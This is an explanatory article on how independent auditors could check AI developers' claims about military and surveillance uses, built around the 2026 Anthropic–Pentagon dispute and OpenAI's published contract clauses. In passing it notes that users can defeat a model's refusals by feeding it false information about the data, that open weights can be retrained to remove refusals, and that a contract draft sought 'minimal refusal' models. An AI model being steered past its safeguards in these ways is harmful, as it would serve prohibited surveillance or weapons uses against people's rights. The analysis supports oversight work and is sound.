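# Third-party auditing of AI developers' claims about permitted civilian and military uses

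## Why developers' promises about use need outside checking

Third-party auditing of permitted-use claims means that someone independent of both the developer and its customers checks what the developer tells the public about how its AI models are used. A permitted-use claim states that customers do, or do not, use a model for a particular purpose. For example, a developer might claim that nobody uses its model for mass surveillance of a country's own population, or that the model never picks a weapon's target without a person deciding. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each train a few general-purpose models and sell access to them, sometimes in adapted versions, to hospitals, banks, software firms and armed forces. The customer decides where the model runs and what it is used for, so a developer can end up vouching for uses it has no way to observe.

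### One request, two purposes

A technology is dual-use when it serves both civilian and military purposes. With AI models, even a single request can serve both. Suppose someone uploads an aerial photograph of a town and asks the model to mark the damaged buildings, list the roads a truck could still use and count the vehicles near the bridge. A relief coordinator could use the answer to decide where to send water. An officer in a targeting cell, which selects and schedules strikes, could use it to work out what the last strike missed and which road the enemy's supplies will take next. The photograph, the typed words and the answer can be identical in both cases. Similarly, an English translation of a phone call in a local dialect may help a rescuer find a trapped family or help an analyst find a particular man.

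The two cases differ in their end use, meaning what the customer does with the model's output, and the request may not reveal it. A filter that reads only requests will therefore refuse some legitimate ones and allow some harmful ones. Mistaken refusals come to light because the customer complains. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), recounts that Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. When a harmful request passes because it looks harmless, the customer has no reason to complain.

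### Usage policies and the parties

Developers set out what customers may do in a usage policy, which customers accept along with the product. A developer may have more than one. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military work was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Reading a developer's commercial policy may therefore not be enough to learn what its military customers are allowed to do.

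Other companies often stand between the developer and the user. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft, runs the computers, and an integrator builds the model into a larger system for the end customer. Palantir, a data-analysis company, did this with Claude, which reached classified US networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement law, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that such an arrangement spreads rights and restrictions over several contracts. The developer's own agreement with the government may therefore not settle how the military uses the model in the field.

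The customer is the last party in this chain. The auditor and the public, which relies on the claim, are outside it. People do act on these claims. In early March 2026, after OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position, and a consumer boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. OpenAI amended its terms within days. Employees, subscribers and the company all acted on contract language that they knew mostly from announcements and social media posts.

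### The American dispute of 2026

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new departmental platform. The Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to drop those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Department that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that existing surveillance law had not been written with AI's abilities in mind.

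In a strategy memo on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the Department's bargaining position a general rule. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Department buys AI services. That language lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's own policy says. He also told the Department to prefer models free of usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this instruction as aimed at technical safeguards as well as contract clauses.

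Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If the company refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or the Department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The San Francisco court later held it against the government that these threats treated the same product as both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes a Pentagon statement that described the principle at stake as "the military being able to use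 technology for all lawful purposes".

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. It accepted "any lawful use" and tied the contested applications to existing law and Pentagon policy. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. All seven agreements permit "lawful operational use", according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms*. Their other terms may differ. The Associated Press's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026) cites a person familiar with one of the agreements, who said it called for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights. The person was not authorised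 to speak publicly, and the news agency did not name the company.

Meanwhile, on 9 March, Anthropic filed two cases against the designation, one in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington. It filed two because the Department had based the designation on two statutes, and Congress allows challenges under the second only in the appeals court.

The San Francisco case ended on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had penalised it without first giving it a hearing. She also found that the designation did not fit the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The ruling set aside the designation and blocked the government-wide ban. It did not require the Department to buy anything, since both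 sides agreed that it could choose its own suppliers.

The Washington court instead ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed blog summary of the opinion, sets out the reasoning. The majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that any person, with or without bad intent, might manipulate a product so that it fails to function. On that reading, the law covers a developer that trains its limits into each new version of a model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two rulings are compatible on that point. They conflict on free speech, because the majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and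 not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had never meant the law to reach a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the Department's terms and being designated a supply chain risk.

Neither case is quite over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court for a rehearing, and the court had not decided by 20 November, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*. A government appeal in the San Francisco case was also still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The military has nonetheless stopped using Claude. It did so well after the Department's target of late August because Claude was embedded in so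 many systems, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a South Korean report that relays the BBC's account of 5 October.

### Who would know

The lawsuits were about the government's power to exclude a supplier. Neither required a judge to decide whether anyone had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or to kill without human control, while Anthropic's contracts forbade both. It is not obvious who could have answered that question. The District Court for the Northern District of California took it as undisputed that the military usage policy was purely contractual, that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means, and that the company could not directly see how the Department used its model. Anthropic could therefore truthfully state what it had prohibited, but could not say from its own knowledge whether the customer had complied.

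A developer could ask how its model is being used, but one episode suggests that asking may count against it. An Anthropic executive raised questions with a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic filed with the Washington court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Department's justification for the designation, listed this questioning among several reasons to regard the company as a risk. Yet Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and the administrative record in San Francisco does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. A supplier that reads the record will still be slower to ask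 its contractor such questions.

Developers' accounts of one another do not help much either. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI says its arrangement lets it independently verify that customers respect its limits. The two companies compete for the same customers, and outsiders have no evidence to judge which account is right.

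Tillipman argues that contract law mostly does not fill the gap. In a standard federal contract, a supplier that objects to what the government is doing must usually keep performing and seek relief afterwards, and that relief is usually money. Many AI deals appear to use more flexible "other transaction" agreements, under which even that procedure applies only if the parties wrote it in. A developer may have the right to terminate, but by the time it does so, the conduct has already happened. All of these remedies also depend on the developer finding out about the breach, and nobody has provided a way for it to do so.

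The Constitution and surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a software contract says, and the officials and judges who apply them have powers that no auditor will ever have. The protection they give the public is a more serious objection to outside checking, but enforcing the law doesn't establish whether a developer's promises were kept. Anthropic wanted its surveillance limit because it thought that some of the surveillance AI makes possible would be lawful. An agency could therefore obey the law and still use a model in ways the developer had told its users and staff that nobody would.

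The claim about autonomous weapons presents a similar difficulty. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the US campaign in Iran through Palantir's system. This is compatible with a promise that the model does not direct fully autonomous weapons, as long as a person really weighs each proposal before anyone fires. If officers approve long lists in seconds, it is doubtful that the promise is being kept. The customer holds the evidence that would distinguish the two situations: who reviewed each proposal, for how long, with what other information, and how often they rejected one.

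### What an audit is

The most familiar outside check is the audit of company accounts. Managers state that the accounts give a fair picture of the business, and published accounting rules define what that means. An independent accountant examines invoices, bank records and procedures, compares them with the rules and signs an opinion, which lenders and shareholders use. The audit has five parts: a claim, criteria, evidence, an independent practitioner and a user of the report. When a practitioner reports on whether someone else's claim meets stated criteria, accountants call the work an attestation engagement.

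The same parts apply to AI, though they fit less well. Suppose a developer claims that no customer used its model for mass surveillance of Americans during 2026. The criteria must define surveillance, specify how many people make it "mass", and establish whether the claim covers customers who reach the model through an integrator. Accountants get their criteria from standard-setters, but here somebody has to write them, and a developer that writes them alone can choose definitions it is sure to meet. Evidence might include contracts, records of requests, system settings and interviews with the customer's staff. The practitioner must be independent of both the developer and the customer, and must also have permission to examine any classified work. The report's users include legislators, investors, a hospital choosing a supplier and an engineer deciding where to work, who need it because they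 cannot inspect anything themselves.

An audit also differs from what the Pentagon objected to in its March statement, which was a vendor that would "insert itself into the chain of command". An auditor who examines a period after it has ended does not approve operations and cannot switch anything off, so the audit would not give a company a veto. The military might still refuse such an audit for other reasons, above all secrecy.

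Checking how a model is used is different from testing the model, but the two are easily confused, partly because AI companies often use the word "audit" for both. Testers give a model prompts and record what it does, such as whether it can help plan a cyberattack, how often it refuses, and how its answers compare with a human expert's. Before each new version of Claude entered service in military systems, cloud providers and the Department ran security tests and their own evaluations, with prompts that mimicked real tasks. Anthropic neither performed nor supervised them. The results helped show whether the model was fit to use, but they could not show what anyone later used it for. A model that scores well at picking faces out of crowds may only ever be used to sort a museum's photographs. One that refuses every test question about surveillance may still translate and summarise the messages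 that a surveillance programme has collected, if each request looks harmless.

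## Turning a promise into claims an auditor can test

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company's public account of its Pentagon deal, lists three "red lines" that rule out using its models for mass surveillance within the United States, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. An auditor cannot yet check these commitments, because OpenAI has not defined the terms or made clear whether it is vouching for its contract, its software or the Department's conduct. The auditor needs to settle those points in writing before anyone looks at evidence.

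### Five tests for criteria

Auditors have rules for deciding whether a written standard is good enough to audit against. The international rules for claims other than company accounts are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). American standard-setters based their own attestation rules on it, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

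Criteria are relevant if a report based on them helps its readers decide something. A reader who shares Anthropic's worry about lawful surveillance gets little help from a report that the Department broke no surveillance law. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could change the reader's decision. A definition of "use" that covered OpenAI's direct service to the Department but left out models supplied through an integrator would be incomplete. Reliable criteria lead different auditors to much the same answer in similar circumstances. As long as "mass" is undefined, one auditor might draw the line at a thousand people and another at a million. Neutral criteria do not favor a particular result. Having the Department help the developer write the criteria would not ensure neutrality, because both want a clean report.

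Criteria are understandable if the intended readers can follow them. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, adds that they should not be open to significantly different interpretations. This is difficult for the weapons promise because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

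A claim that cites a law can still be too vague to audit. ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under the law. If they could, the law is too vague to use alone, and managers have to write down how they applied it and why. The auditor then reports against both the law and that explanation. Similarly, ICAEW says an auditor checking how a company shared out royalties can use the contract's clauses as criteria, but may need the parties to agree on what the clauses mean. In OpenAI's case, the company and the Department would need to agree on a written interpretation. A weaker form of audit would still require this work, because criteria that are unsuitable for a high level of confidence are also unsuitable for a lower one.

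ISAE 3000 lets the parties design criteria for a single engagement, provided the criteria wouldn't mislead the report's readers. Those readers must also be able to see the criteria. If the criteria are contract terms that only some people may read, the auditor has to warn everyone else in the report, and may restrict the report to those people who can read the terms. A public report must therefore restate the criteria in full unless the contract clause is published.

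### Four claims inside one promise

OpenAI's announcement says the Department will not be able to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. The company is "confident that this cannot happen" because of its safety stack (the filters and monitors it runs around the model), the contract language and existing law. It is citing software and documents to support a claim about what a customer will do. A single promise like this mixes four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

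The contract claim is that the signed agreement contains the restriction. An auditor tests it by reading the agreement, including any definitions or later clauses that might weaken the restriction.

The control claim is that something exists to enforce the restriction. A control might be a classifier, an automated model that flags or blocks requests that look prohibited, or an engineer who reviews the flagged requests. The evidence includes design documents, the running system's settings and a demonstration, all of which may relate to a single day.

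The effectiveness claim is that the controls worked throughout a stated period. A classifier that was running when the auditor visited may have been off for six weeks earlier in that period, so the evidence has to cover all of it. This evidence includes logs of outages and changes, a sample of flagged requests, and a record of what staff did about each one.

The use claim, that no prohibited use occurred, does not follow from the other three. A contract can prohibit surveillance and a classifier can run perfectly while an analyst sends hundreds of harmless-looking requests that add up to surveillance. The use claim can also be true of a developer with no controls, if its customers never tried anything prohibited.

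The use claim is the hardest to test. One confirmed violation disproves it, but an auditor who finds none has not proved it, because there may be one in the records nobody examined. Much of the evidence also concerns purpose, which the customer knows but the developer usually does not. ISAE 3000 requires whoever makes a claim to have a reasonable basis for it, and the auditor's work cannot serve as that basis. A developer that cannot see how its customer uses the model, as Anthropic could not, lacks such a basis. The Department might have one, so it may be the more suitable party to make the claim.

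### What the published clauses commit the Department to

OpenAI has published several sentences of its contract. They begin by permitting the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Most of the restrictions that follow refer to laws and Department policies.

**Autonomous weapons.** The Department agreed that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". The public red line has no such condition. To apply the clause, an auditor must first find a rule that requires human control. The contract cites a Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human judgment in this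 sense is not obviously the same as human control. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, points out that the directive does not define "appropriate". The government has called it a flexible term that can vary between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not stop OpenAI's model from directing it. An auditor could then truthfully report compliance with the contract while the model did what the red line rules out.

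The word "independently" again raises the problem of officers who approve targets in seconds. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, cites Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute on each target the AI proposed. Usable criteria would have to specify what a reviewer must see and do for the model's direction to no longer count as independent. The contract's requirement that autonomous systems be rigorously tested before deployment is easier to audit because testing produces records.

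OpenAI's defence of this red line relies more on where the model runs. The company supplies the Department only through the cloud, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model to run on the device itself (edge deployment). Astral Codex Ten replies that an AI in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. This seems right, since cloud-only supply rules out only weapons that must work without a connection. An auditor could therefore confirm that no model runs on a device without confirming that OpenAI is keeping to the red line.

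The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same structure, covering decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". A scoring system would fall outside the clause if no rule required human approval, even though OpenAI itself gives social credit as an example of what the red line prevents.

The February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The digital-rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" meant, and according to whom. Axios' *Scoop* reported that a clause naming only private information would have left location, web-browsing and financial data from commercial brokers "up for grabs".

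OpenAI announced two additional sentences on 2 March. The first prohibits, consistent with applicable laws, "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the Department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through personal data bought commercially. The additions close the gap that Axios described, at least for deliberate use. They also omit the word "mass", so on their face they prohibit surveillance of even a single American.

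The argument since then has been about the qualifiers. Tillipman thinks "intentionally" may negate the prohibition, because the parties could disagree about whether the prohibition covers information on particular Americans that turns up as a by-product of a broader task. Laperruque shows how large such a by-product can be. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one in a hundred was American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, and the buyer could still say it was not looking for them. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) describes an earlier case. In 2013 the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, denied at a Senate hearing that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans, then added "Not wittingly". Documents Edward Snowden leaked a few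 months later showed that the agency did so routinely.

Intention is also awkward to audit, because the evidence for it is mostly what the customer wrote about its own purposes. A foreseeability criterion would be easier to apply. The auditor would judge whether the person who set the task could have expected the output to single out Americans.

"Surveillance" is no clearer. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that the word covers collecting data but not searching data it already holds. A language model reads, sorts and connects data that someone else has collected, so under the government's definition, much of what it could contribute would not be surveillance. Fortune (2026) reports that experts have long warned about this ability to turn scattered records into a comprehensive picture of a person's life. The second sentence's reference to "use" of commercial data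 suggests a broader meaning, which Laperruque finds encouraging but unresolved. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept that he doubted the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers on private citizens as surveillance.

Tillipman explains that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" has two possible readings. It may reinforce a ban that stands by itself, or it may limit the ban to surveillance that those laws already forbid. She thinks the rest of the published text supports the second reading, because that text leaves interpretation to the government. On that reading, the clause probably fails ICAEW's test for vague laws. One auditor could decide that analysing a purchased database of Americans' movements was lawful and therefore permitted, and another could decide the opposite. According to Laperruque,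 the executive branch has never published its legal rationale for such purchases, and no independent court has ruled on them.

OpenAI's staff read the agreement more strictly. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying that the Department had not asked for help with collecting or analysing bulk data on Americans, and that the contract rules such help out. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's partnerships with national security agencies, said that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do such things. In response, The Intercept cited a declassified 2022 report in which the government described its own collection of commercial data, including by the Department. An auditor would need to know whether the prohibition depends on Mulligan's view of the law, because it may then not cover the data purchases at all. If Barak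 is right, the contract forbids something the government considers lawful, and the two parties could confirm that in one sentence.

**Changes in the law.** OpenAI says that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen the limits. In the published sentences, only the weapons directive is dated. The opening permission refers to "applicable law" without a date, and the Astral Codex Ten writers argue that later clauses do not automatically override it. Their lawyer was very sceptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. Tillipman says that nobody can assess this without the full agreement. An auditor with the full agreement could look for a clause that fixes the date and add the rules as they stood on that day to the audit criteria. Any gaps in those rules would remain.

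OpenAI also says that its deployment architecture will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly through classifiers that it runs and updates. This claim is about what the company can do, so an auditor would want to know whether OpenAI has actually done any such verification, on which requests, and whether its records show anything about purpose, which the requests alone may not reveal.

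The control may also conflict with the permission. Tillipman asks which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack but has not published the clause that grants this discretion. Astral Codex Ten calls that power the only one of OpenAI's methods that might work, so an auditor should look for the clause early.

### Rewriting the surveillance clause

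The first sentence of the 2 March additions can serve as a worked example. It needs three definitions before anyone can test it.

"Surveillance" could mean collecting, searching, sorting or analysing information about identifiable people, whatever its source. That definition would include the Army's payroll, so it needs exceptions for people the Department deals with as staff, contractors or patients. "U.S. persons and nationals" could mean citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents. "Intentionally" could cover any task whose author sought information about such people or could have expected the output to single them out. An auditor who also checked the public red line would need a number for "mass", such as 1,000 people within 30 days. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, but publishing it would let readers dispute it.

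The table applies these definitions to a six-month period. The dates, controls and time limits are examples.

| Claim | Testable wording | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | From 1 July to 31 December 2026, every signed agreement that gave the Department access to OpenAI's models prohibited surveillance of US persons, as defined. | Signed agreements and all amendments, from both parties | One agreement without the prohibition, or a clause that overrides it |
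| Control | On 1 July 2026, OpenAI ran a classifier on every request from the Department and had staff assigned to review each flag. | Design documents, system settings, a demonstration | A way to reach the model that bypasses the classifier |
| Effectiveness | Throughout the period, the classifier never stopped for more than an hour, and staff reviewed every flag within two working days. | Outage and change logs, a sample of flags and reviews | A longer gap, or flags that nobody opened |
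| Use | During the period, nobody in the Department used the models for surveillance of US persons, as defined. | Usage records, tasking orders, interviews with the Department's staff | One confirmed case |

### Which text is in force

To test the contract claim, an auditor must first establish which document is the contract. OpenAI has released only excerpts. When a member of the public pressed Mulligan for more, she replied that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language with you". Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify matters only by releasing the contract. Some of the excerpts were not yet in force when the public first read them. Axios reported on 2 March that the two sides had agreed on the additional surveillance wording but had not formally signed it.

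A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit brought out more of the paperwork. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Department's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines.

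One version of OpenAI's contract contradicted the company's account of its safeguards. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, this version, numbered P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", which it described as models designed for national security use that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both parties signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of P00003. The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

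A Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the file was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the file was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such wording. He said the file appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

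Both parties now say the phrase is not in the contract, and misfiling a draft would be a fairly ordinary mistake. But the Pentagon's statement covers only active contracts, so it would also be true if a version with the phrase had been signed on 6 February and replaced on 27 February. OpenAI's statement rules that out. The later version has a section under the same "Mission Models" heading that could settle part of the question, but the government redacted the text. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case, could not establish anything further.

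The wording would matter to the control claim. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" likely meant few or no safeguards on the model. The phrase could also describe a model that rarely refuses on its own while separate classifiers block prohibited requests. An auditor would need to read the final text and then examine the system to tell which meaning applies.

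The auditor can avoid depending on either party's account by asking both for the documents separately. OpenAI's legal department and the Department's contracting office would each supply the signed agreement, every amendment and attachment, and any side letter. The auditor would compare the two sets word for word, check that the version numbers, signatures and effective dates match, and work out which text applied on each day of the audited period. Drafts are also worth requesting, because a rejected draft with OpenAI's comments would directly support Evans's account.

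Public procurement records provide a third source. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, covers OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. It shows that the parties extended the end date by a year to June 2027 and raised the potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999, although the Department had announced the agreement as worth $200 million. The entry was last modified on 31 March 2026. It doesn't include the agreement's clauses, but an auditor can use it to find an amendment that neither party handed over.

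The auditor also has to look beyond the publicly discussed contract. According to Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command, which was active on 2 March when OpenAI announced that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. Cyber Command is separate from the NSA, but one officer has led both, so the auditor would need to check whether the exclusion applied to staff who work across the two. Poulson adds that other transaction agreements do not have to appear on USASpending, the government's main public spending website, so a search there will miss some contracts. Both parties should therefore confirm in writing that their lists of contracts are complete. If the lists or the contract texts still differ, the auditor has to resolve the difference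 before testing anything else, because nobody can judge a control against a restriction whose wording is in dispute.

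## Tracing where the model runs and who controls each part

Once the auditor knows which contracts are in force, they have to find every copy of the model that the claim covers. A deployment route is the path by which a model reaches its user, and one customer may have several. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, reports that Claude was available for classified work through both Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Testing the controls on one route would show nothing about the controls on the other, so the auditor has to identify all the routes before testing any of them.

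Auditors check a warehouse in both directions, comparing the ledger with the shelves to find recorded goods that do not exist, and the shelves with the ledger to find goods that nobody recorded. An audit of where a model runs can use the same method with two lists. The developer would list every model version it has delivered, with dates, recipients and invoices, and the customer would list every system that sends requests to a model. An entry that appears on only one list suggests that someone has forgotten or left out a route to the model.

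The auditor then follows one real request along each route, a procedure accountants call a walkthrough, noting at each stop which organisation runs the machine, what the machine records and who can read the record. Suppose an officer opens an aerial photograph on an integrator's platform and clicks "assess damage". The platform writes the prompt, adds reports from other databases, sends everything to the model and shows the answer on a map. A developer with complete logs would see the platform's wording but not what the officer did with the map. Albergotti, who has discussed this with people at Palantir, says language models usually make up 10% to 20% of one of the company's customised applications. Most of the evidence about end use is probably in the rest of the application.

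### Five routes compared

The table shows the usual arrangement for each route, though a contract can change almost any entry. Edge machines are computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

| Route | Who holds the logs | Who runs the classifiers | Who can change the model | Who can cut off access | Who knows the purpose |
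|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer, at any time | Developer | Customer |
| Commercial cloud | Cloud provider and customer | Cloud provider, sometimes the developer | Developer makes new versions; provider installs them | Cloud provider; developer by withdrawing the model | Customer |
| Integrator's platform on a classified network | Integrator, cloud provider or customer | Integrator or customer, if anyone | Developer before delivery; customer decides whether to install a replacement | Customer or integrator | Customer; integrator in part |
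| Customer's own or edge machines | Customer | Customer, if anyone | Developer before delivery; customer afterwards, if it can retrain the weights | Customer | Customer |
| Openly released weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, if anyone | Anyone with a copy | Nobody, once copies have spread | Whoever runs the model |

The developer's control decreases from the top of the table to the bottom. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. When a model runs on a customer's own machines, the supplier may see nothing, as Microsoft acknowledged in 2025 about software that its customers run on their own servers. The last column hardly changes, because even on its own service a developer can only infer a customer's purpose from the requests.

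The model's own training is the one control that starts out on every route. The Washington appeals court relied heavily on this point in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and has disabled certain tasks, such as making biological weapons. It also found that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing things government users asked for on more than one occasion. A developer can therefore shape what a model will do on a network it will never be able to reach. (Someone who downloads open weights can train the refusals away.)

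But training is poorly suited to enforcing the two promises at issue in the American dispute. In a leaked memo quoted by The Decoder, Amodei argues that a model lacks information about whether a person is reviewing its answers or whether its data came from Americans. Users can often defeat a refusal by giving the model false information about the data. This argument seems right, and it also applies to separate classifiers that read only the same text.

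Some deployments don't fit any single row. OpenAI says it supplies the Department through the cloud but runs the safety stack itself, with security-cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". That would give OpenAI much of the control it has on its own service, even on a classified network. An auditor would add a row for this deployment and ask whether being "in the loop" lets the cleared staff read the Department's prompts or only talk to its users. The auditor would also ask whether the Department must approve OpenAI's classifier updates before they take effect.

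### How financial auditors handle outside providers

Financial auditors have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. When a company pays its staff through a payroll bureau, its auditor can't check the reported wages without knowing how the bureau works. A bureau with 2,000 clients avoids 2,000 separate auditor visits by hiring one auditor to examine its controls and giving the report to every client. Accountants call the bureau a service organisation.

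In the United States, a SOC 1 report covers controls that affect the clients' financial accounts, and ISAE 3402 is the international standard for the same work. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Either report can be Type 1, which covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, or Type 2, which also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

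A SOC 2 report on a developer could help an auditor of permitted-use claims by showing, for example, that only authorised staff could read the logs, or that nobody could switch off a classifier without a second person's approval. But none of SOC 2's five categories covers what customers use the service for. To cover that, the developer would have to ask its SOC 2 auditor to add criteria on permitted use, which the SOC 2 rules allow.

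An audit report on a service organisation can treat its subcontractors in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the report covers the subcontractor's controls along with the service organisation's. The auditor tests both, and the subcontractor has to cooperate and put its own claims in writing. Under the carve-out method, the report names the services the subcontractor provides but leaves out its controls. The service organisation still has to explain how it monitors the subcontractor, and readers who want to know more must get a separate report.

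Carving out is common and costs less, and it would be reasonable for a cloud provider that has its own report covering the same months. It would be a poor choice for an integrator on a classified network. The integrator writes the prompts, decides where the answers go and may hold the logs, so a report that excluded it would leave out most of what matters.

The last part to trace is the customer-side control, which the claim depends on but only the customer can operate. Auditors call it a complementary user entity control. A payroll bureau may process every instruction correctly and still pay someone who left in March, because the client never reported the departure. The bureau's report therefore lists prompt notice of departures as the client's responsibility. The client's own auditor, not the bureau's, tests whether the client gives that notice.

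A report can be accurate about the developer without covering what the user does. In a hypothetical report on Anthropic for 2025 that carves out Palantir and Amazon, the auditor finds that Anthropic put both prohibitions in its usage policy, tested each model before delivery and controlled who could alter it. The auditor lists "the customer uses the model in line with the policy" as a customer-side control. Every sentence in the report could be true and its conclusion favourable even if an office in the Department had spent the year using Claude to compile files on Americans.

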